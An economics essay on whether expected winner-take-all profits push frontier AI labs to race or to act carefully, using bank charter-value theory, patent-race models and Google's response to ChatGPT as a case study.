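# Expected winner-take-all profits as a cause of racing among AI companies

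## Why a firm with something to lose may be careful

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. There are very few. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) places OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the leading edge, with xAI as a possible fourth. A lab is racing when it develops faster, or with less care, than it would if its rivals' progress did not matter. It shows restraint when it accepts delay or cost to lower the risk of serious harm, such as by delaying a finished model's release for more safety tests.

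A lab might race for several reasons, including fear of a rival's intentions, scientific ambition, and money. Investors have valued companies in this industry at more than half a trillion dollars, which makes sense only if they expect very large profits.

Expected winner-take-all profits give a company a reason to hurry if hurrying is how it gets them, and a reason to take care if an accident could take them away. Which effect is stronger isn't obvious. Economists studied the reason for care in detail in the 1980s, when American banks were failing at a rate not seen for fifty years. They argued that a bank with good prospects will be careful because it has more to lose, and the same reasoning may apply to other firms.

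### What a bank has to lose

Economists use "rent" to mean profit above what it takes to keep resources in their present use. A bank earns no rent if its shareholders get only what they could earn elsewhere for the same risk, even if its accounts show a healthy profit. If it is the only bank in town and can pay depositors a percentage point less than the going rate, most of that point is rent.

A bank also needs a licence, called a charter, to operate. Charter value, which many economists call franchise value, is the present value of the future profits a firm would lose if it failed or lost its licence. Money due later counts for less in present value, so at a discount rate of 10 per cent, a rent of 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, trace the rents of American banks partly to laws that kept competitors out and partly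 to some banks' better management or long relationships with borrowers that made lending cheaper.

Limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose only what they have put in, gives them less reason to be careful. Suppose the owners put 8 into a bank, the depositors put in 92, and the bank loses 30. The owners lose their 8, and others bear the remaining 22.

People who lend to a reckless company ordinarily ask for higher interest or take their money out. But the government insures bank deposits, and insured depositors have little reason to do either. American banks in this period also paid a flat rate for the insurance, whatever risks they ran. So the owners kept the winnings from a gamble while the insurer covered most of the losses. This is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others bear the losses. The owners' own stake in the bank holds them back,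 and the St. Louis Fed's *Deposit Insurance Reform* likens that stake to the deductible on an insurance policy.

### The gamble in numbers

Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, pointed out that a bank that fails loses its charter, which may be worth more to the owners than what they could gain by gambling. The reasoning above leaves out this loss, so it implies that a bank should gamble as hard as its supervisors allow.

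Suppose a bank's owners have almost none of their own money in it. A safe loan earns them 4. A gamble earns them 20 half the time and otherwise ruins the bank, in which case the insurer covers the depositors' losses and the owners get nothing. With no charter to lose, the owners compare 4 with an average of 10, and they gamble. They do this even if the gamble loses money overall. If the bank's failure costs the insurer 30, the gamble loses 5 on average (half of 20 minus half of 30), but the owners still average 6 more than they would from the safe loan.

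Now give the bank a charter worth C. The safe loan keeps it for certain and the gamble loses it half the time, so the owners gamble only if

10 − C/2 > 4,

that is, only if the charter is worth less than 12. At 15 they are careful; at 9 they are not. Nothing in this depends on the owners having a conscience. They ignore the insurer's bill of 30 in both cases, and the charter restrains them only because it is theirs and would go down with the bank.

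The owners' own money also discourages gambling. If they have 5 in the bank, they lose that too if it fails, so a charter worth 7 is enough to stop them. In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz therefore treat franchise value as a kind of intangible capital. Their general condition, like the example, is that a bank stays prudent as long as the extra profit from one period of gambling is smaller than the franchise value multiplied by the chance of losing it. In the example, the extra profit is 6 and the chance is one half.

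Marcus also concluded that the threat to its charter can make a bank either extremely cautious or extremely risky, and that the risky policy becomes more likely as the charter loses value. A rough intuition for why a bank would avoid moderate risk is that a little extra risk endangers the whole charter for a small gain, whereas owners who have already accepted a good chance of ruin may as well pursue the largest possible winnings. Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, found a similar all-or-nothing pattern when he let a bank choose its level of risk in each period. He thought it might explain how solvency problems can appear suddenly after a long run of small changes.

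### What competition does to the charter

As Suarez notes, Marcus took the charter's value more or less as given. In the example, the obvious source of that value is the safe loan. If the 4 is all rent and the owners expect it every year, the charter is worth 40 at a discount rate of 10 per cent, far above the 12 needed to keep them careful.

Then competitors arrive, and the bank has to pay its depositors 3 more to keep them. The safe loan now earns 1. The gamble earns 17 if it succeeds, or 8.5 on average, because if it fails the insurer has to pay the depositors, including the extra interest. The charter's value has fallen from 40 to 10. The value needed to keep the owners careful has risen from 12 to 15, because the extra interest reduces the profit on the safe loan by 3 but the average profit on the gamble by only 1.5. The charter is now worth too little to keep the owners careful, so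 they gamble, even though the odds and the rules are the same as before.

This is roughly the mechanism in Hellmann and colleagues' model, where competition for deposits lowers banks' profits and therefore their franchise values, and beyond some point banks no longer gain from being prudent. Under perfect competition, the rents disappear. Suarez shows that the threat of closure then has no effect on what a bank does, because the bank has no rents to lose.

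The weight owners give to future profits matters as much as the size of the rent. At a discount rate of 40 per cent, the original 4 a year is worth only 10, which is below 12, so the owners will gamble even if their bank is comfortable.

*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) used the argument to explain the American bank failures. Flat-rate deposit insurance had given banks an incentive to gamble since the 1930s, yet the system had worked well for most of its fifty years. Keeley hypothesized that banks had been careful because their charters were valuable, and that growing competition had reduced that value. States had protected their banks by restricting branches and shutting out banks from other states, and a federal ceiling limited the interest that banks could pay on deposits. Over time those protections weakened, and outsiders such as money market funds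 began to offer savers a close substitute for a bank account.

To test this, Keeley estimated franchise value, which does not appear on a balance sheet, by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with an estimate of their replacement cost. The excess is roughly what investors will pay for future rents. He measured risk by how much capital a bank held against its assets and by the interest it had to pay on large certificates of deposit, which are too big for insurance to cover in full, so their holders care whether the bank survives. The working paper that preceded the article, Keeley (1988), describes the sample as 85 large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1970 to 1986. According to Hellmann and colleagues, Keeley found a direct relationship between the reforms that increased competition, the fall in franchise value and the rise in bank failures.

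The starkest case is the savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which lent mainly on mortgages. Their franchise value fell for many of the same reasons, and a rise in interest rates around 1980 sharply reduced the value of the mortgages they held. Demsetz and colleagues report that many thrifts responded by using fully insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial real estate. Hellmann and colleagues cite estimated losses of $180 billion, or 3.2 per cent of American GDP. The episode fits the theory well, but it doesn't show whether lost franchise value or lost capital led the thrifts to gamble, because they lost both within a few years and either loss would have been a reason to do so. Later data on banks have not settled the matter either. Demsetz and colleagues found that banks with high franchise value behaved more safely between 1986 and 1994, but *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*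 (De Nicolò, 2025) rejects the hypothesis for 1995 to 2023.

### From banks to AI labs

Applied to AI, the argument is that a lab expecting large profits for years, whether or not it had the best model at any given time, would have a lot to lose from causing a disaster. Customers might leave, courts might award damages, or a government might shut it down. The lab would therefore have reason to test for longer and release later. A lab that makes little profit and expects none in the future has less to lose, and because of limited liability, its owners would not pay for most of the harm a very serious accident did to others. On this view, a market with a few comfortably profitable incumbents would be safer than one with fierce competition.

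Applying charter value to AI companies is an analogy. Marcus and Keeley were writing about banks, and published work that applies the idea directly to frontier labs is hard to find. The closest work makes different arguments. Goldstein and Salib defend a modest amount of market power among AI companies because the prospect of profit pays for innovation; they do not claim that it makes anyone careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across most intellectual work). In that model, a more fragmented industry runs a higher risk of catastrophe, which resembles Keeley's argument about competition, but the mechanism is different. Fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, which firms want because it raises their chance of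 reaching AGI first.

The analogy also depends on two features of banking that a lab may not share. First, a bank's owners know that supervisors will close it if it becomes insolvent, but the penalty for an AI accident is much less certain. Second, a bank that turns down a gamble gives up some profit but keeps its charter even if a competitor takes the gamble and wins, whereas a cautious lab may lose its position if a rival's gamble succeeds.

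People who expect racing would dispute that second feature. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, describe the leading labs and their investors as betting hundreds of billions of dollars that the gains from AI will go to the company with the best model. If the labs believe this, the profits they hope for do not yet belong to any company, and a lab that spends extra months on safety may lose out on them to a competitor.

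Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the bet is a bad one, because customers can switch models instantly and the labs' own suppliers are monopolists. Goldstein and Salib likewise expect cheaper followers to keep matching the best models after about six months, which would leave the leader little time to profit from its lead. Both pairs may well be right about who will profit. But the labs' conduct depends on the profit they expect, and the hope of taking nearly all of it can hurry a company just as much when that hope is mistaken.

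An example from Demsetz and colleagues can support both views. Their imaginary FirstRisk Bank, which has little capital and little or no franchise value, lends to a risky high-tech start-up. The start-up grows into the leader of its industry, and the bank's relationship with it becomes a source of steady profit. The bank's owners now have something to lose, so they give up risky lending. The example is meant to show that franchise value makes a bank more careful. But FirstRisk gained its franchise value by gambling, and if its owners had foreseen that value, they would have had more reason to make the loan. The profits that investors expect of frontier labs are also mostly still to come, so it is unclear whether they make labs more careful or give them more reason to take risks.

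## Profits kept by surviving and profits won by being first

Profits far in the future can make a company careful as well as make it hurry. A bank's charter value consists of future profits, and its owners are careful today in order to keep them. The comfortable bank in the earlier example earned 4 a year, which made its charter worth 40, and about 6 of that 40 came from profits more than twenty years away.

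The two kinds of profit differ in what a firm must do to get them. The bank gets its profit of 4 each year as long as it stays open, whether or not it is bigger or quicker than a rival bank. A lab that expects a fortune from building the best model before anyone else has to both stay open and beat its rivals.

### Retained value and the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the two kinds of expected profit separate symbols. Retained value, B, is what a firm keeps as long as it survives, whichever firm is ahead. The prize, Π, is the extra value that goes to the firm that gets ahead. The winner ends up with B + Π and every other surviving firm with B. With N firms, the prize as a fraction of all the value at stake in the industry is

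π = Π/(Π + NB),

which is the prize share. In Gan's model a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake, so a lab survives only if the whole industry does. A real lab could also fail alone, because of a lawsuit or a lost licence, and it would lose its retained value then as well.

Suppose there are three labs, each with a retained value of 20, and a prize of 60. The value at stake is 120 and the prize share is one half. If the labs have equal chances of winning, each can expect 20 from the prize on top of its retained 20, so each is worth 40 to an investor who ignores risk and delay. That investor would pay the same for a company outside the race that will make 40 as long as it survives.

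Both companies are considering six more months of safety tests. The delay would cut the lab's chance of winning from one third to one sixth and so cost it 10, a quarter of its value. The other company would lose only some interest. But an accident that ruined either company would cost its owners the full 40, because a ruined lab cannot collect the prize. The prize therefore gives the lab a reason to avoid disaster, as retained value does, but also a reason not to wait. An outsider who knows only that a company is worth 40 can work out how much its owners would lose from ruin, but not how much they would lose from delay.

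### Four companies

A search engine with no serious competitor earns money from advertisers every day and will keep earning it unless something ruins the company. Nearly all of its value is therefore retained value. Like a bank with a valuable charter, it has little to gain from launching a risky product a month early. A serious competitor could give it more reason to do so.

Two labs with large expenses and no sales can expect different kinds of profit, depending on what they plan to sell. One might be developing a model that reads medical scans, for hospitals that will buy from any supplier who meets their standard. There is room for several suppliers, so the lab's expected profits are mostly retained value even though it hasn't earned anything yet. The other might be trying to automate AI research before anyone else, in the belief that whoever does it first will stay ahead for good, so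 almost all of its value is the prize.

Conversely, a lab may have billions in revenue and very little retained value if its customers switch to whichever model is best, and can do so as easily as Garicano and Saa-Requejo think. The lab earns this month's revenue by having this month's best model, and it needs the best model again next month to keep that revenue.

But easy switching also limits how much a lab can lose from a delay. If the lab earns 10 a month while it has the best model and releases the next one three months late, it loses 30, and then the customers come back. If customers stayed for good with whoever served them first, the lab might lose the whole market through the same delay. Gan also says that arriving first might help a lab without settling who leads, because customers can switch to a later model. Contest sensitivity, κ, measures how strongly a firm's odds of winning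 the prize depend on arriving early. When customers switch freely, more of a lab's income is a prize, but contest sensitivity may be lower, and a lab has less reason to rush for a lead it can't hold.

A lab that needs a revocable licence is most like Marcus's bank. Driverless-car companies already operate under permits of this kind. If the regulator licenses every lab that passes its tests, and the licensed labs share the market comfortably, the licence protects retained value and its holder will be reluctant to endanger it. But customers might still all choose the licensed lab with the best model, in which case a lab would need both the licence and the best model to earn anything.

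Suppose a lab earns a profit of 100 only if it is ahead and still has its licence. With full testing, it has a 50 per cent chance of being ahead and a 90 per cent chance of keeping its licence, so its expected profit is 45. If it skips some tests, its chance of being ahead rises to 60 per cent and its chance of keeping the licence falls to 80 per cent. Its expected profit rises to 48, so it skips the tests. Under a stricter regulator, skipping tests might cut the chance of keeping the licence to 70 per cent. The expected profit from skipping them would then be 42, so the lab would do the full testing.

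Under Gan's definitions, the whole 100 counts as prize, because a lab that is behind gets none of it. A serious enough threat of losing the licence still restrains the lab. Any retained value the lab would lose with the licence strengthens the case for testing, so the balance depends on the sizes of B and Π as well as on the odds.

### How secure is a monopoly?

The search engine company could take its time because nobody threatened its profits. If a new product might replace the company's old one, its behaviour depends on who else could launch the new product.

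Suppose the monopolist expects to earn 60 from its old product and could earn 100 from a new one that would make the old one obsolete. Launching the new product would gain it only 40, because it would lose the 60. An entrant with no old product would gain the full 100. If development costs 50, only the entrant will develop the new product.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, showed that an invention that makes an existing product cheaper to produce is always worth less to a monopolist than to an inventor who charges royalties to a competitive industry. If the invention cuts costs far enough, the difference equals the monopolist's entire old profit. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

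New products complicate the result, because a monopolist may sell the new one alongside the old. If the company could make 100 from the new product and still keep 30 of its old profit, launching would gain it 70. An entrant would have to compete with the old product and might make only 60, so the monopolist would have the stronger incentive to launch. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, note that this can happen when the new product suits different customers rather than simply being better. A search company might be in this position if people asked a chatbot some questions and still used search for others.

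The replacement effect has little to do with safety, although it can look like restraint from outside. The owners of a bank with a valuable charter turn down a gamble because it might ruin them, whereas Arrow's monopolist would hold back even a perfectly safe product just because it would compete with one the monopolist already sells.

Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent anything. He regarded a temporary monopoly, which new firms could enter with their own innovations, as closer to competition. *Competition and Innovation* therefore describes Arrow's monopolist as "secure", meaning that when it invents a better process, it replaces only itself.

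Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. Suppose a rival will launch the new product if the incumbent doesn't, leaving the incumbent with 20. The incumbent can't keep its old profit of 60 either way, so it now chooses between 100 and 20. Launching gains it 80, compared with 40 before. The rival might make only 50, because it would have to compete with the old product. If whoever spends most wins the market, the incumbent can outspend its rival.

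Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, explains the result by comparing total industry profits. A monopolist earns more than two competitors combined (here 100 against 70), so the incumbent stands to lose more than the rival stands to gain. In Gan's terms, the incumbent has a retained value of 20 and is racing for a prize of 80. Counting all 60 of its present profits as retained value would overstate that value by 40. In this example the prize is worth more to the incumbent than to the rival, whereas Gan's model gives all the labs the same prize.

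Gilbert acknowledges that the argument holds only under strict conditions. The biggest spender must be nearly certain to win, and the winner's patent must keep out everyone except the former monopolist, which can still sell its old product. There must be no other way into the market. The incumbent must also start with no competition and be unable to buy exclusive rights from the winner afterwards. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, disputed this last condition, arguing that if firms can trade patents, an entrant who is better at research always wins the patent race. If cheaper followers catch up as quickly as Goldstein and Salib expect, AI labs are also far from having the perfect protection that the model assumes.

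*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1982 working paper; journal article 1983) replaces the assumption of certainty with a model in which spending more on research makes a discovery more likely but never guarantees it. Reinganum concluded that the incumbent then invests less than the challenger, because it keeps collecting its old profits until one of them succeeds, and a discovery of its own would end those profits sooner. Gilbert adds that her result holds for inventions radical enough that the old product no longer limits what the winner can charge, and for some lesser ones. He says that if the old product remains a close substitute, an incumbent may invest more than twice as fast as a potential entrant even when discovery is uncertain.

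A simple sum, much cruder than Reinganum's model, shows how these results fit together. Let q be the chance that the rival will succeed if the incumbent does nothing. Doing nothing leaves the incumbent with 60 if the rival fails and 20 if it succeeds. The gain from launching the new product is therefore

100 − [60(1 − q) + 20q] = 40 + 40q.

The incumbent's gain is Arrow's 40 if q is zero and Gilbert and Newbery's 80 if q is one. When q is above one quarter, the incumbent has more at stake than the rival, which would make 50. But if the new product would leave the incumbent with nothing and give the rival the full 100, the incumbent's gain is 40 + 60q. That is less than 100 unless the rival is certain to succeed, so the rival has more reason to try, as Reinganum found.

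An incumbent's eagerness to race thus depends on how much of its old business would survive a rival's success and how likely its managers think that success is. They can change their minds about the likelihood very quickly.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a dominant search engine and a chatbot years before ChatGPT. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, mostly from search advertising. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, draws on accounts from current and former employees to describe what Google did with the chatbot.

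Daniel De Freitas, an engineer, had started the chatbot as a side project called Meena, and Google described it in a research paper in 2020. His team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer, a senior researcher, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. The two men tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Executives let the Assistant team experiment with it but did not allow a public demonstration.

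De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company. Google again considered a release for its conference in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, had claimed that LaMDA was sentient. He said the company decided against the release when his claim began to cause internal controversy.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 5 December James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, was still stressing the "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). About a week later, employees asked at a Google meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, replied that Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and so was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could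 Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*, Slashdot's summary of a CNBC report. But the summary also quotes Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, as saying that 2023 would be a "point of inflection".

Pichai issued a "code red" directive in December, according to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*, and ITPro reports that he reassigned departments to work on AI. By 1 February, Google had asked one of its AI teams in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2023). On 6 February, the day before a Microsoft event about putting OpenAI's technology into the Bing search engine, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that used some of the LaMDA technology. Google gave the public limited access to Bard in March. Sissie Hsiao, who led the Bard team, later recalled that Google had wanted "quality over speed, but fast", and Quartz reports that the team had 100 days.

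This looks very much like an incumbent raising its estimate of q. Before November 2022, a Google chatbot would have competed mainly with Google's own search results. Afterwards, a competitor's chatbot threatened those results whether or not Google released one. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Lemoine told TheWrap, in *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, that if ChatGPT ever became a real threat, "they'd just bite the bullet and release LaMDA".

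The reports are less clear about why Google had waited. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, executives feared that public demonstrations could hurt Google's reputation and search advertising. They may have worried that people would chat instead of searching and so see fewer advertisements, which would be the replacement effect. Or they may have worried that an embarrassing chatbot would make people trust Google less, which is closer to the charter value argument. Dean's remark about wrong answers suggests the second worry. Reputation is therefore only partly a rival explanation, since a good reputation is one of the things a profitable company keeps by avoiding disasters.

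Google had reason to worry. Alphabet's shares fell 8 per cent, losing about $100 billion in market value, after an unimpressive presentation of Bard on 8 February, according to Wikipedia's article *Google Gemini*. But investors may have been reacting as much to the prospect of Google losing to Microsoft as to the presentation.

A simpler explanation is that the chatbot wasn't good enough. The Verge (2022) reported that Google's executives said the technology was too immature and had problems including bias, toxicity and a tendency to make things up. These problems were real. Early versions of Bard produced "comically bad" racial stereotypes, according to Android Authority, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations with its new Bing after users reported disturbing ones.

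But quality alone can't explain the timing, because none of these accounts describes a sudden improvement in LaMDA that winter. Judging by its explanation in Fox Business, Google had also become willing to release something less finished. It said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, and that with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect.

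Competition is the obvious reason for Google's haste, but ChatGPT had also changed what the public would tolerate. Many people had used a chatbot that invented facts and had liked it anyway, so a flawed chatbot from Google would probably have caused less embarrassment in early 2023 than a year earlier. Releasing one became less risky at the same time as waiting became riskier, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to Google's haste. Google may also have been less hasty than it seemed, because it had been testing search products with AI-written answers internally since early 2022.

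A company may hold a model back even if it has no large business to protect. OpenAI at first withheld an early language model, GPT-2, from the public, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a massive scale. Google's managers may have had similar worries unrelated to advertising. They had also just been through public disputes over the departure of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and over Lemoine's claims, which would probably have made them wary of another.

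Google's search profits probably made it more cautious before November 2022 and more hurried afterwards, though the reports can't show how much. The risks were wrong answers and offensive remarks, so the case is better evidence about when a company launches a product than about how a lab would treat the risk of a catastrophe.

Google did not lose the market by being late. By May 2026 its chatbot, since renamed Gemini, had 900 million regular users, and Google was finding ways to use AI to make more money from advertising, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Pichai had told employees in February 2023 that some of the company's most successful products were not the first of their kind. The search business may never have been in as much danger as the "code red" implied, or Google may have saved it by hurrying.

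## When a larger prize makes a firm less careful

Hurrying can raise a company's chance of getting ahead but lower its chance of surviving. Simple algebra shows how retained value and the prize affect this trade-off differently.

### The best speed

Let x be the company's speed, S its chance of surviving, and p its chance of winning the prize if it survives. As x rises, S falls and p rises. A survivor keeps B and has a chance p of also getting Π, while a ruined company gets nothing. The expected payoff is therefore

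S(B + pΠ).

Gan uses the same expression, except that Gan's labs also discount later profits and share one another's risk of disaster.

At the best speed, going very slightly faster makes no difference to the payoff. Write S′ and p′ for the changes in S and p per unit of extra speed, so that S′ is negative. The payoff then changes by S′(B + pΠ) + Sp′Π. Setting this to zero and rearranging gives

−S′/S = p′Π/(B + pΠ).

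The left side is the cost of speed, measured as a proportion of the company's chance of survival. If going a little faster cuts that chance from 0.90 to 0.89, the company gives up about 1.1 per cent of it. It also gives up 1.1 per cent of its expected value, because all of that value depends on surviving. The right side is the reward for speed, measured as a proportion of what a survivor can expect to have. The company gains by speeding up while the reward is larger than the cost, and it should stop where they are equal. (If the cost never catches up, the company goes as fast as it can, much as Marcus's banks went to one extreme or the other.)

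Retained value, B, appears only in the denominator on the right. As in the charter value argument, increasing B makes the reward for speed smaller relative to what the company already has, so the company slows down.

The prize appears both above and below the line, because a ruined company also loses its chance of winning. Dividing through by B turns the right side into

p′(Π/B) / (1 + p(Π/B)),

so what matters is the size of the prize relative to retained value. A higher ratio always favours speed, but the expression can never exceed p′/p. When a company hopes for little besides the prize, doubling the prize nearly doubles what it gains from speed and also nearly doubles what it would lose in a disaster.

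The right side also equals p′/p times the fraction of a survivor's expected value that comes from the prize. If N firms are evenly matched, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and the fraction of value that comes from the prize is the prize share, π.

### Two speeds compared

Suppose a company has only two options. If it is careful, its chance of survival is 0.98 and its chance of winning is 0.30. If it is fast, they are 0.90 and 0.50. Its expected payoffs are

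careful: 0.98(B + 0.30Π) = 0.98B + 0.294Π

fast: 0.90(B + 0.50Π) = 0.90B + 0.45Π.

Speed costs the company 0.08B and gains it 0.156Π. It therefore pays only if the prize is more than about 0.51 of retained value.

With a retained value of 100 and a prize of 40, being careful is worth 109.8 and being fast is worth 108, so the company is careful. If the prize rises to 200, being careful is worth 156.8 and being fast is worth 180, so the company is fast, even though it is now worth far more than before.

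Doubling both the retained value and the prize doesn't change the company's choice, because the ratio between them stays the same. With a retained value of 200 and a prize of 80, the payoff is 219.5 from being careful and 216 from being fast, so the company is still careful. With a retained value of 200 and a prize of 400, the payoffs are 313.6 and 360, so it is still fast. The more valuable company isn't always the hastier one, because the careful company here is worth 219.5 and the fast company before doubling was worth only 180.

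Even a company with no retained value (B = 0) does better by being cautious if full speed is dangerous enough. Caution is worth 0.294Π, while speed is worth half of Π times the chance of surviving at full speed. Caution is therefore worth more if that chance is below about 0.59, however large the prize is.

That limit is loose, since it allows a 41 per cent chance of ruin. If the prize is 0.4 times retained value, the company will hurry only if the chance of ruin at full speed is below about 9 per cent. This threshold rises to 22 per cent when the prize is twice retained value, and to 35 per cent when it is ten times retained value. The company therefore loses most of its caution while the prize is still fairly modest.

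### When the total matters

Doubling both B and Π changed nothing because neither speed nor caution cost any money, though they usually do. Suppose the company's retained value and the prize are both 100. Being fast is worth 135 and being careful is worth 127.4, a difference of 7.6. If going fast also requires spending an extra 10 on computing, the company won't do it. If both the retained value and the prize double, the difference becomes 15.2, which is enough to pay for the computing.

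Greater scale can also make a company more careful. In the earlier case with B = 100 and Π = 40, caution was better by only 1.8, so the company will skip a testing programme that costs 3. At twice the scale, caution is better by 3.5 and the company pays for the tests. A larger company therefore has more reason to choose the more expensive option, whether that is speed or safety. Frontier labs spend heavily on computing to go faster, so speed looks like the more expensive option for them, though a delay for testing can be expensive too.

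A company may also lack the money to go fast, even when doing so would be profitable. Suppose going fast requires spending 40 on computing, and the founders will sell investors no more than a fifth of the company. If investors think the company is worth 135, the founders can raise only 27. If a larger prize doubles that valuation to 270, they can raise 54, which is enough. A larger prize can therefore let founders enter a race they could not have funded themselves, even if their attitude to risk stays the same.

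### More rivals and research spending

A larger prize also attracts rivals. Economists have studied how firms respond to rivals using models of patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes all the profit from it. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each firm pays a lump sum x at the start for a success rate h, which is its chance per unit of time of making the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. A firm working alone with a rate of 0.5 per year would take two years on average. Spending more raises the rate, eventually with diminishing returns.

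If the rivals' combined success rate is a, the discount rate is r and the prize is worth Π on the day a firm wins it, the firm's expected profit is

Πh/(a + h + r) − x.

Rivals and discounting both reduce what a firm can expect to earn from its spending. Loury found that each firm spends less as the number of firms rises, because its spending is less likely to win the prize. The first discovery still comes sooner, because more firms are looking for it.

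Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed how firms pay. Apart from a fixed cost F, a firm in their model spends x per year until somebody wins, so its expected profit is

(Πh − x)/(a + h + r) − F.

Now each firm spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals.

A numerical example shows how much the timing of the payments matters. Suppose the prize is 100, there is no discounting or fixed cost, and a success rate of h a year costs 100h², so doubling the rate quadruples the cost. Firms pay this cost once at the start in Loury's model, and every year until the race ends in Lee and Wilde's.

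| | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Paid once: spending per firm | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Paid once: average time to discovery | 17 months | 10 months |
| Paid yearly: spending per firm per year | 11.1 | 18.4 |
| Paid yearly: average time to discovery | 18 months | 7 months |

Going from two firms to four halves each firm's chance of winning. A given success rate still costs the same if firms pay at the start, but if they pay yearly, the extra rivals also shorten how long each firm has to pay.

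Having more rivals also makes it less attractive to let the race continue. With two firms paying yearly, being in the race is worth 33 to each, so winning 100 today would be a gain of 67. With four firms, being in the race is worth only 14, so the gain is 86 and each firm spends at a higher rate, but for a shorter time. In this example, each firm's total spending over the race falls from about 17 to 11 on average, so the two models' results differ less than their headline findings suggest.

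In both models, a larger prize also leads firms to spend more. If the prize in the example doubles, each firm's spending doubles when it pays once and quadruples when it pays yearly. Firms in both models invest more than is best for society, because part of the winner's gain is profit that a rival would otherwise have earned.

Loury also let firms enter freely. If small research programmes are inefficient, firms keep entering until the costs of competing use up the expected profits, and too many enter. A set-up cost has a similar effect in the example. If each firm must spend 12 before it can begin and then pays for its research once, raising the prize from 100 to 200 increases the number of firms from five to nine and cuts the average time to discovery from about eight and a half months to about four.

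No firm in these models can cause a disaster, so the models explain how hard firms work but not how much danger they accept. Retained value would not slow the firms in Loury's model, because nothing they do puts it at risk. The results bear on safety only if faster progress is itself dangerous, for instance because it leaves less time to study each new system. In that case, a larger prize could increase the danger by leading firms to spend more on research, even if no firm skipped a test.

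A frontier lab pays for some things in advance, such as data centres, and for others as it goes, such as salaries. The two models therefore leave open whether a new competitor would make an existing lab spend more or less, but they give a much clearer reason to expect a larger prize to make it spend more.

### The size of the prize and the odds of winning it

The prize for coming first can be small even in a large industry. Suppose two companies share an industry worth 240. If each keeps 100 whatever happens and the leader gets another 40, the company in the earlier example chooses to be careful. If each keeps only 20 and the leader gets another 200, being careful is worth 78.4 and being fast is worth 108, so the company hurries. The industry is worth the same in both cases, but in the second, much more of that money depends on which company comes first.

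Speed must also improve the odds of coming first by enough to offset the added risk of not surviving. Suppose going fast raises the company's chance of winning only from 0.30 to 0.32. Its chance of both surviving and winning then falls from 0.294 to 0.288, so no prize, however large, could make speed worthwhile. But if going fast raises the chance of winning to 0.90, a prize worth 0.16 times the retained value is enough.

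In the general condition, Π is the size of the prize and p′ is how much speed improves the odds of winning it. Gan's contest sensitivity, κ, also captures the effect of speed separately from the size of the prize. Suppose the best-selling AI model earns its owner an enormous profit, but customers choose it mainly for its reliability. A company that believes this may become more careful as the prize grows, because a disaster would cost it more and an early launch would gain it almost nothing.

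Winner-take-all competition is a strong reason to race because a small lead decides who gets nearly all of a large prize. Evidence that one company will dominate the market therefore shows that companies should hurry only if being early affects which company dominates.

### Firms that are behind

Reinganum called the models by Loury and by Lee and Wilde static because each firm chooses one level of spending at the start. A real company can see that it is losing and change its plans.

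Suppose a lab's model scores 50 on the test that customers care about, and its rival's will score 60. A reliable method would add 5 points. An unreliable method would add 12 points a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3. If customers pay in proportion to quality, the lab earns more on average with the reliable method. If they all buy the best model, the lab is certain to lose with the reliable method but wins a quarter of the time with the unreliable one. The rival doesn't have this reason to gamble because it is already ahead.

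*R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader of a long race chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004; published in a journal in 2007) models two players who choose how variable their progress is without changing its average. In this model, patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

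This result doesn't require the loser to get nothing. Each player's income rises with its lead, but only between a floor and a ceiling. A player close to the floor has little more to lose by falling further behind and a lot to gain by jumping ahead. The opposite is true for a player close to the ceiling.

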